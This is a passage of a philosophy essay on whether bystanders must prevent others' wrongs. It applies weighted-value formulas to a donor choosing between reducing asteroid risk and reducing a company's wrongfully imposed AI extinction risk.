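The fourth step also seems too demanding. A further reason to prevent grave violations of rights would be enough to resist the argument, even if there were no such reason to prevent harmless fibs. But that reason would have to outweigh four lives, and the comparison between the attack and the accident suggests that it doesn't.

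### Benefits that count for less

The 2018 chapter *The Means Principle and Optimific Wrongs* argues against the second step. It holds that the five people are not entitled to have a sleeping man's body as a shield. He may therefore get up and walk away, and other people may wake him or move him. Similarly, a tenant whose flat stays warm because of the heating downstairs can't complain if the neighbour turns it off. This removes an objection to rescuing the man, but it doesn't show that the passer-by has to rescue him.

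Sinclair (2016), in *Preventing Optimific Wrongings*, agrees with Mogensen that people do not generally act wrongly when they fail to prevent such acts. But he argues that in key cases a bystander acts wrongly if her reason for not intervening is that the outcome will be better. If she lets the stranger push the hiker so that the five will live, the hiker's death becomes part of her plan too.

This resembles the odd result Segev noticed, that the benevolent bystander acts wrongly and the lazy one doesn't. But Sinclair's conclusion doesn't have to imply that the lazy bystander does nothing wrong. If the five lives can't justify her inaction, and helping would be no burden to her, she still has the ordinary reason to save the hiker and no reason not to.

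In the 2025 conference paper *Solving the Problem of Optimific Wrongs by Reinterpreting Non-Consequentialist Duties*, Lohmar generalizes a similar idea. Lohmar rejects simply adding a duty to prevent immoral acts, because people should not prevent a wrong by committing the same kind of wrong. If that duty were strong enough, a bystander who could stop two murderous surgeons only by killing an innocent porter might have to kill the porter.

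Instead, Lohmar suggests that a duty such as the duty not to kill may weaken the reasons in favour of killing rather than add a reason against it. Suppose each life normally counts as one unit. On the usual view, the surgeon has five units of reason to operate and a separate duty not to kill, worth ten units. The bystander isn't the one killing, so she still weighs five lives against one. On Lohmar's view, the five lives might count for only half a unit in total when the surgeon saves them by murder. If they count for as little in the bystander's decision, the patient's one life outweighs them, and she should stop the surgeon.

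This explains the paradigm cases without giving extra weight to wrongs. It could also apply to a donor deciding whether to stop a company from releasing a dangerous AI system. If the release would wrong people, the cures it might bring could count for less in her decision. But the danger wouldn't count for more, so she would have no additional reason to stop a release that had no benefits.

### Whom a bystander has to protect

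Most wrongs that people fail to prevent are ordinary. In *Letting Others Do Wrong*, Doggett (2020) describes a friend who constantly tells small lies to make himself look good, and whom Doggett never corrects. He also imagines a vegan on a plane who lets the stranger in the next seat eat a beef burrito. Even if lying and eating meat are wrong, Doggett and the vegan seem to do nothing wrong by not intervening, but someone who knows that a friend abuses children must stop him.

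Respect for other people's choices, friendship, or the trouble and futility of interfering might explain why the vegan may say nothing. Doggett rules these out by supposing that the passengers will never meet again, that the stranger would be equally happy with a vegetable burrito, and that the vegan could easily get him to switch for good. He still thinks the vegan may stay silent. His explanation, which he calls the Protection View, is that it is wrong to let someone do wrong when, only when and because the wrong has a victim whom the bystander has a duty to protect from it. He thinks eating the burrito has no such victim, because the same animals would die whatever the stranger ate.

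The size of a wrong does not directly settle whether someone should prevent it. Doggett thinks it is sometimes permissible to keep reading philosophy papers when one could be caring for neglected children instead. Yet he also thinks he should stop someone from punching a mutual friend, even if the punch would hardly hurt.

Doggett argues that the reason to protect a victim has nothing to do with wrongdoing as such. If a tiger attacks a man, a bystander who could scare it off by raising the alarm should do so, even though the tiger does nothing wrong. In a case adapted from McMahan, a murderer is about to push ten people off a cliff, while falling rocks are about to crush ten others. A bystander can save only one group. Doggett thinks she may save either, and that she has the same reason to save each.

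She is permitted to save either group, but this doesn't prove that the reasons are exactly equal. If one person in the second group would also lose a shoe, she could presumably still save either group. So the example is evidence against giving wrongs a large extra weight, but they could have a small extra weight that doesn't determine whom she ought to save.

Doggett also discusses bystanders who aren't sure whether someone is doing wrong. Leaving the person alone can be the cautious choice, but it isn't always. If a driver is about to run over a box the size and shape of a baby, the cautious passenger tells him to steer round it. Similarly, a donor who is unsure whether an AI company's risks are justified can't assume that leaving the company alone is the cautious choice.

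### A trigger pull that can't hurt anyone

Somebody might get hurt in all these cases except the harmless lies and promises. Pure risk is a better test, because a bystander who knows that no harm will follow can prevent only the wrong. Suppose the third housemate has seen that Shooter's one round is two chambers away from firing. Shooter doesn't know this and is about to pull the trigger without spinning the cylinder again. As in the original game, she will play only once and Target will never find out.

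As with the unloaded gun, there is a wrong to prevent here only if the completed-wrong view is evidence-relative or belief-relative, in which case the wrong is grave.

The housemate should certainly say something if that is all it takes to stop her, and perhaps he should miss his train to do it. It is much harder to believe that he ought to break his own wrist. If a shelf in the next room were about to fall and break a sleeping guest's finger, and he could either stop her or deal with the shelf but not both, it seems that he should deal with the shelf.

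Some readers will disagree, but they may not fully believe that the gun is harmless. If there were even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the housemate had miscounted the chambers, Target, with 42 years left to live, would lose 15 days of life in expectation. That would justify quite a lot of effort, but the effort would be for the sake of her life, not to prevent a harmless wrong.

None of the writers discusses this case, but their premises have implications for it:

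| Premise | Reason to stop the harmless trigger pull |
|---|---|
| Constraints on doing harm, intending harm or using people | None, since the housemate does none of these by standing by |
| A requirement on everyone to minimize violations | Yes, if imposing the risk violates a constraint |
| Brownlee: defence for the attacker's sake | Probably, if it extends to harmless attacks, but only without undue cost |
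| Mogensen: no general reason to prevent wrongs beyond the harm to their victims | None simply because the act is wrong |
| Sinclair: limits on using a good outcome to justify inaction | None from this alone, as the housemate is not relying on a good outcome |
| Lohmar: duties that weaken the reasons for an act | None, since there is no harm to set against Shooter's reasons |
| Doggett: protection owed to victims | A duty only if he owes Target protection from risk as well as injury |

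Lohmar's proposal fits the case rather well. Given Shooter's information, playing has a one-in-six chance of killing Target, and her wish for a thrill counts for little or nothing against that, so she ought not to play. The housemate knows there is no such chance. The proposal can therefore explain both why she acts wrongly and why he needn't give up anything to stop her.

Doggett's view leaves more room for disagreement. In one of his examples, a parent lies to an eleven-year-old about Santa Claus, which exposes her to ridicule at school. She can reasonably be angry with her other parent for letting the lie continue, but not with a cousin who did the same. What a bystander owes therefore depends on the bystander's relationship to the victim. If Target's mother had watched the game without intervening because she knew the chamber was empty, Target might well feel let down. Target would have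 less of a complaint against a stranger who did the same.

The test detects only a reason to prevent wrongs that applies even without harm, but wrongdoing might instead make a harm more important to prevent. If preventing a wrongful death counted for 20% more than preventing an accidental one, the extra reason would disappear when nobody was going to die, so the test would miss it. Segev's comparison of the lost arms does test for this kind of extra weight, and it also suggests that any such weight is small.

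If nobody has a reason to prevent harmless wrongs, Segev notes, that would count against using the law to prevent them, apart from any case for punishing them. But it wouldn't protect reckless people from the law, because legislators can't tell in advance which drunk drivers will get home safely. A donor has the same difficulty with AI. Unless she knows that a system is safe, she has to consider the expected deaths as well as the wrong.

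### The wrongdoer should stop first

Some people think that wrongdoing gives a bystander less reason to act. Shooter could remove the whole danger by putting the revolver down, so why should the housemate risk his wrist? Similarly, a donor might ask why she should pay to make an AI system safe when the company that built it could pay for the work itself or not release the system.

Barry and Øverland make a distinction that supports part of this complaint. If a man has contributed to the danger facing a child, others could in principle force him to make large sacrifices to save her, or even harm him if necessary. If he merely comes across her, his duty depends only on his ability to help. He clearly has to accept some burden, but how much others may force him to bear is controversial. So there is good reason to make the company pay before asking the donor.

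But this reason concerns who should bear the burden, and it can't help Target if Shooter refuses to stop. Target is in as much danger as she would be if Shooter had no duty to remove it. In Doggett's example, the child abuser also has the first duty to stop, but his friend must still intervene when he doesn't. It would be perverse if a wrongdoer could release everyone else from their duty to help by ignoring her own.

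The prior duty does affect how a bystander should act. If the housemate could stop Shooter by breaking either her wrist or his own, he may break hers. If he hurts himself, she owes him the cost of treatment. Similarly, a donor might campaign for a law that makes AI companies pay for independent safety tests instead of funding the tests herself. If the law would take three years to pass and the company plans to release its system in one, she may have to fund the tests anyway and argue later about who should pay.

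She also has to consider what the company would do without her gift. Suppose she gives $10 million for safety research, and the company responds by cutting its own safety budget by $6 million. Her gift then adds only $4 million of research, and the other $6 million subsidizes the company. That is a good reason to look for another project, or to make the gift conditional on the company maintaining its own spending. But if the company would not have paid for the research, her gift adds the full $10 million, and the company's failure to do its duty does not excuse her from giving it.

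## How much the answer changes the comparison with natural risks

Suppose again that a donor can remove a one-in-ten-thousand risk to all 8 billion people from either an asteroid or an AI system, at the same cost, saving 800,000 lives in expectation. (Assume that a company is imposing the AI risk without justification.)

To calculate how much the wrong adds to the value of removing the AI risk, let *N* be the number of people exposed, *p* each person's chance of death, *h* the weight of preventing a death, and *w* the extra weight of preventing it if it would be wrongful. For the completed-wrong view, also let *s*(*p*) be the weight of preventing one person's wrongful exposure to a risk of size *p*.

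| What the donor removes | What removing it is worth |
|---|---|
| The asteroid risk, on either view | *Nph* |
| The AI risk, on the harm-based view | *Np*(*h* + *w*) |
| The AI risk, on the completed-wrong view | *Nph* + *Ns*(*p*) |

If *h* is 1, these values are in units of one accidental death. If *w* is 0.2, removing the asteroid is worth 800,000 and removing the AI risk is worth 960,000 on the harm-based view.

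The figure of 0.2 is only an illustration. Segev's comparison of the lost arms suggests that *w* is small, perhaps zero. But if the extra weight of wrongs explains why a bystander must stop the murderous surgeon, *w* must be above 4, because the bystander lets five people die to prevent one wrongful killing. Removing the AI risk would then be worth more than five times as much as removing the asteroid.

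### When the two views agree

Both AI formulas include *Nph*. The harm-based formula adds *Npw* to this term and the completed-wrong formula adds *Ns*(*p*), so the two views agree exactly when *s*(*p*) = *pw*. If they agree in the example, wrongly exposing someone to a one-in-ten-thousand risk would have a ten-thousandth of the extra weight of wrongly killing her, and the AI project would be worth 960,000 on both views.

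This condition is natural on accounts that derive the wrong of risking from the wrong of harming. Maheshwari holds that risking an act is worse when the act itself is more wrong, so *s*(*p*) should rise with *w*. She also says that the wrong of risking depends on the risk itself. We may give a starving person food that has a trivial chance of poisoning him, but not food that very probably will. So *s*(*p*) should also rise with *p*, and presumably reach *w* when the death is certain.

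Multiplying *p* by *w* is the simplest rule that fits, but multiplying *w* by the square of *p* also fits. The second rule would make the wrongs in the example worth only 16 deaths instead of 160,000.

Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, objects to this kind of multiplication in theories based on duties. In his example, a driver considers taking a truck across farmland where children play and where he would not see them. Driving across is wrong, and at least as wrong in the school holidays, when more children are about. But if it is harvest time, when strict rules keep the children away, and the truck is carrying food to a famine, he ought to drive across. Tenenbaum thinks such cases show at most that the verdict moves in one direction as a risk grows, not that people should multiply the seriousness of each possible wrong by its probability. Multiplying makes sense for an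 investor who wants as much money as possible, but Tenenbaum thinks duties concern what kinds of act people may do, not how much of something they should bring about.

This is a reasonable objection to using the formula to decide what the company may do. The donor is more like the investor, because she is choosing which danger to remove. If she has any reason to prevent other people's wrongs, it is probably a reason to want fewer or less serious ones.

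Even when the totals agree, only the completed-wrong view makes the 160,000 certain. On the harm-based view, that figure is the average value of a one-in-ten-thousand chance of preventing wrongs worth 1.6 billion. The difference matters to anyone who distrusts calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses, a worry that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* mentions. A donor who ignored such chances would have no reason to remove the asteroid, but on the completed-wrong view she could still have a reason to stop the company. That position would be strange, because she would care about the wrong of risking people's lives but not about the risk itself.

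### Where the two views part

The views come apart if *s*(*p*) follows some other rule, or if exposing someone and killing her count as two wrongs. This table keeps *w* at 0.2 and gives the value of removing each risk, in accidental deaths:

| | Risk of 1 in 10,000 | Risk of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid | 800,000 | 800 million |
| AI, harm-based view | 960,000 | 960 million |
| AI, completed-wrong view, *s*(*p*) = *pw* | 960,000 | 960 million |
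| AI, each exposure worth a fixed 0.001 | 8.8 million | 808 million |
| AI, *s*(*p*) = *pw*, but only from 1 in 1,000 upwards | 800,000 | 960 million |
| AI, exposure and killing both count, each worth *pw* | 1.12 million | 1.12 billion |

The fixed weight might represent a wrong that doesn't depend on the size of the risk, such as having everyone at one's mercy. It makes little difference when the risk is 10%, but when the risk is one in ten thousand, it makes the AI project worth eleven times as much as the asteroid project.

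For one person, that result implies that the donor should leave her facing a natural risk of one in a thousand to spare her a wrongful risk of one in ten thousand. Few people would be grateful for that choice. If there is a fixed weight, it is probably far below a thousandth of a death. At a ten-millionth of a death, it would add only 800, or 0.1%, to the value of the AI project.

With a threshold of one in a thousand, the completed-wrong view gives the donor less reason to prefer the AI project than the harm-based view does, because it implies that a smaller exposure wrongs nobody, whereas on the harm-based view a resulting death might still wrong its victim. (Slavny's condition, which requires a wrongful act, would remove this difference.) The value of removing a risk also jumps at the threshold, from 8 million just below it to 9.6 million just above it, although the two risks are practically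 the same.

Some people may want wrongs above the threshold to outweigh any benefit. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, explains why this view is hard to make coherent. If some amount of good can outweigh a small risk of violating a duty, it seems a larger amount should be able to outweigh a larger risk.

On the view in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, *s* also depends on how abnormal a catastrophe would be. The donor would therefore have to know how a system might fail as well as how likely it was to fail.

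The last row makes sense only if the exposure is wrong for an independent reason, such as the company's power over people. But then there is no obvious reason for its weight to be *pw*.

### Adding up eight billion small wrongs

All the formulas multiply by *N*, which assumes that small claims add up. In *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, Lazar describes a choice between sparing each member of a large group a minor headache and saving one person's life. Many people think one should save the life, however large the group. If wrongly exposing someone to a tiny risk is no worse than giving her a headache, perhaps 8 billion such wrongs can't outweigh one death either.

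This does not affect the choice between the asteroid and the AI system, because the same people are at risk from both. Either project removes a one-in-ten-thousand chance of death for each person, and the AI project also prevents a wrong to that person. Nobody has a reason to prefer the asteroid project, so a donor can choose the AI project without adding up different people's claims. The donor needs to add them up only when preventing the wrongs would mean that other people die.

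Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, discusses a choice of that kind, between removing a one-in-ten-thousand chance that 8 million New Yorkers will die and saving 100 Texans who will otherwise certainly die. Removing the risk saves 800 lives in expectation, but two common ways of limiting aggregation favour the Texans, either because each New Yorker's risk is so small or because probably no New Yorker will die.

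Francis's argument for saving the New Yorkers starts from another case, in which a lottery will kill 800 of the 8 million at random, and we can either stop it or save a single Californian from certain death. Surely we should stop the lottery, although each New Yorker has only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of dying in it. Francis adds that the strength of a person's claim shouldn't depend on how many others have claims alongside hers. So it can't matter whether the risks are spread out, so that 800 people are sure to die, or combined, so that either everyone dies or nobody does, as with a risk of extinction.

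The argument seems right, and it helps the completed-wrong view if the wrong of risking derives from the wrong of killing. A small risk of death still matters when other people face certain death, because death is the harm each person faces. The argument gives less support to a fixed weight for a small affront, which is more like the headache.

If a company were wrongly imposing the risk on New York, a *w* of 0.2 would raise the value of removing that risk from 800 to 960. This would change the decision only if the number of Texans were between those two figures.

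People who reject Francis's argument will not find the extra weight persuasive either. *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran 2025) describes a philanthropist who can either save ten patients from almost certain death or fund AI security research. In a country of 100 million people, the research would reduce each person's risk of death from one in a million to five in ten million, saving 50 lives in expectation. With a *w* of 0.2, those 50 lives count as 60, but each person's claim rises only from five in ten million to six in ten million. Anyone who thinks the original claim is too weak to compete with a dying patient's would think the same of the slightly larger one.

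### The value of future generations

Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have lived later. Curran reports that the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill expect at least 100 trillion future people on a very conservative calculation, and consider a quadrillion a more reasonable estimate. If preventing extinction counts as saving those lives, and the asteroid and the AI system would both cause extinction, both sides of the comparison increase by the same number of lives.

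With 100 trillion future lives, removing either one-in-ten-thousand risk saves about 10 billion lives in expectation. The extra weight for wrongs is still 160,000, now only 0.0016% of the total. It still favors the AI project when everything else is exactly equal, but if the asteroid risk were larger by one part in 60,000, the donor should remove that risk instead. Even the fixed weight of a thousandth of a death, which made the AI project worth eleven times as much, now adds less than 0.1%.

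The extra weight stays this small only if extinction doesn't wrong the people it prevents from existing. If each of them counted as the victim of a wrongful death, the AI project would again be worth 20% more. But it is hard to accept that they are victims, since someone who never exists can't have a complaint.

One could also deny that the value of the future determines what people ought to do. Greaves and MacAskill argue that when enough is at stake, duties and personal permissions tend to become insignificant, so people ought to do what is best. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen sees strong grounds for rejecting this principle. The post *In defense of stakes sensitivity* considers the principle extremely modest, because most people who believe in moral constraints already allow high enough stakes to override those constraints.

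Neither position helps the donor much. She would not break any duty by choosing the asteroid project, so there is no constraint for considerations about the future to override. If she adds up the reasons on each side, the larger number far outweighs the smaller one. Curran's argument gives her a better way to resist that result, because it implies that future people's claims on present donors are extremely weak. But if she accepts the argument because she thinks tiny claims don't add up, she must also accept that tiny wrongs don't add up.

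The assumption that both catastrophes would destroy the same future may also be false. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, a disaster that killed billions would not be extinction if some people survived. Suppose the asteroid and the AI system are equally likely to cause a catastrophe that kills all or nearly all people, but the chance that nobody survives is one in ten for the asteroid and one in two for the AI system. The expected loss of future lives is then five times as great for the AI system. Someone who counts future lives should care far more about that difference than about who would be to blame.

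### How likely natural extinction is

The real risks are probably very unequal, although treating them as equal simplifies the comparison. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses how long humans have survived to estimate how high the natural risk could be. If the annual extinction rate is a constant *μ*, the chance of surviving *t* years is *e*<sup>−*μt*</sup>. At a rate of one in 14,000, humans would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the last 200,000 years, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At one in 87,000, the chance would have been about 10%, so the rate is probably below that too. If the record goes back 2 million years, to the origin of the genus *Homo*, the same reasoning suggests that the rate is probably below one in 870,000.

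Humans can calculate the rate only because they have not died out, which may bias the estimate. To account for this, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues model how long a species might take to develop science. If science could appear early by luck, most scientists in a dangerous world would belong to young species, so a long record is still good evidence of safety. In their simplest model, the correction changes the limits by less than a factor of two. The record would be uninformative only if science could not have appeared much sooner than it did, which they find implausible.

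The limits apply to all natural causes together, including unknown ones. This table compares them with Hubinger's minimum estimate of a 10% risk from AI within a decade:

| Upper limit on natural extinction per year | Over ten years | A 10% risk is greater by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | 0.07% | 140 |
| 1 in 87,000 | 0.011% | 870 |
| 1 in 870,000 | 0.0011% | 8,700 |

Their *Author Correction*, published the same year, only adds a source of funding. Baum (2023) poses a more substantial challenge in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*. He argues that the distant past is a poor guide to how dangerous natural hazards are today. Early humans didn't depend on power grids or imported food, so their survival doesn't show that a modern society could withstand the same shock. Pandemics, objects from space and space weather may all be large risks, though he thinks further research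 is needed to show how large.

This is a good reason not to apply the limits to natural disasters in general. But the gap would remain wide even if the natural risk were much larger. If the chance of natural events killing half of humanity were one in 1,400 each year, ten times the highest limit on extinction, the expected deaths over ten years would be about 29 million, compared with 800 million from a 10% risk of extinction.

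### The extra weight next to real differences

A *w* of 0.2 multiplies the value of removing the AI risk by 1.2, and a *w* of 4 multiplies it by 5. Both multipliers are small compared with a factor of 140. If Hubinger is roughly right, AI is the greater danger even when wrongs have no extra weight.

The extra weight could change the ranking if the AI risk were far smaller than the donor thinks. Suppose it were 0.01% over the decade, a thousandth of his minimum, and the natural risk were 0.0115%, the middle limit in the table. The asteroid and other natural dangers would then be slightly more likely than AI to kill everyone, but with a *w* of 0.2 the AI risk would count as 0.012%, just above the natural risk. The donor could not rely on this result, because he would have to know both probabilities to within a few per cent, and nobody knows them that precisely.

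She should also compare what her money would achieve, not just the size of each risk. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) reports that astronomers have tracked 95% of asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and that the chance of one hitting Earth in the next century is about one in 120,000. Suppose that $100 million would halve this chance and, very pessimistically, that such an impact would kill everyone. The money would then reduce the risk of extinction by one in 240,000, saving about 33,000 lives in expectation.

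If the wrong isn't counted, the same sum spent on AI would have to remove one part in 24,000 of a 10% risk to do as much good. With a *w* of 0.2, it would have to remove only one part in 28,800. Her uncertainty about what AI safety research achieves must be much greater than the difference between those figures, so she would learn more by investigating the research than by settling the value of *w*.

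### Nuclear war and engineered pandemics

If wrongs have extra weight, that weight applies to every danger that people wrongly impose on others. A nuclear war could kill people in countries that had no part in it. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think a war between Russia and the United States is unlikely to cause extinction directly, but they cite an estimate that its smoke could cause famines that killed more than 5 billion people. Another team predicts less severe effects. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk of extinction in 1962 was more than four times their highest upper limit on the annual risk from natural causes.

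Estimates of extinction risk from engineered pandemics differ widely. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) derives annual extinction risks from a forecasting tournament, for a future period in which such pandemics have become possible. The risk is 0.00016% using forecasts from superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, and 0.02286% using those from domain experts, which is more than 140 times higher. A donor choosing between pandemics and natural risks would need to decide which group to believe well before she needed an exact value for *w*.

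The extra weight also does not favour AI over these other dangers. If intending to kill makes a wrong worse, a group that releases a virus to kill everyone wrongs people more seriously than a company that takes a reckless gamble with AI. If *w* were 0.3 for the attack and 0.2 for the gamble, preventing the attack would be about 8% more valuable, assuming both were equally probable and cost the same to prevent.

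Some natural risks also involve wrongs. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention that a country might mistake a minor asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate, and that modern travel could spread a natural disease much further than before. If wrongful conduct would cause a share *q* of the expected deaths, then on the harm-based view removing the risk is worth *Np*(*h* + *qw*). If *q* is one half and *w* is 0.2, removing it is worth 10% more than removing a purely natural risk of the same size.
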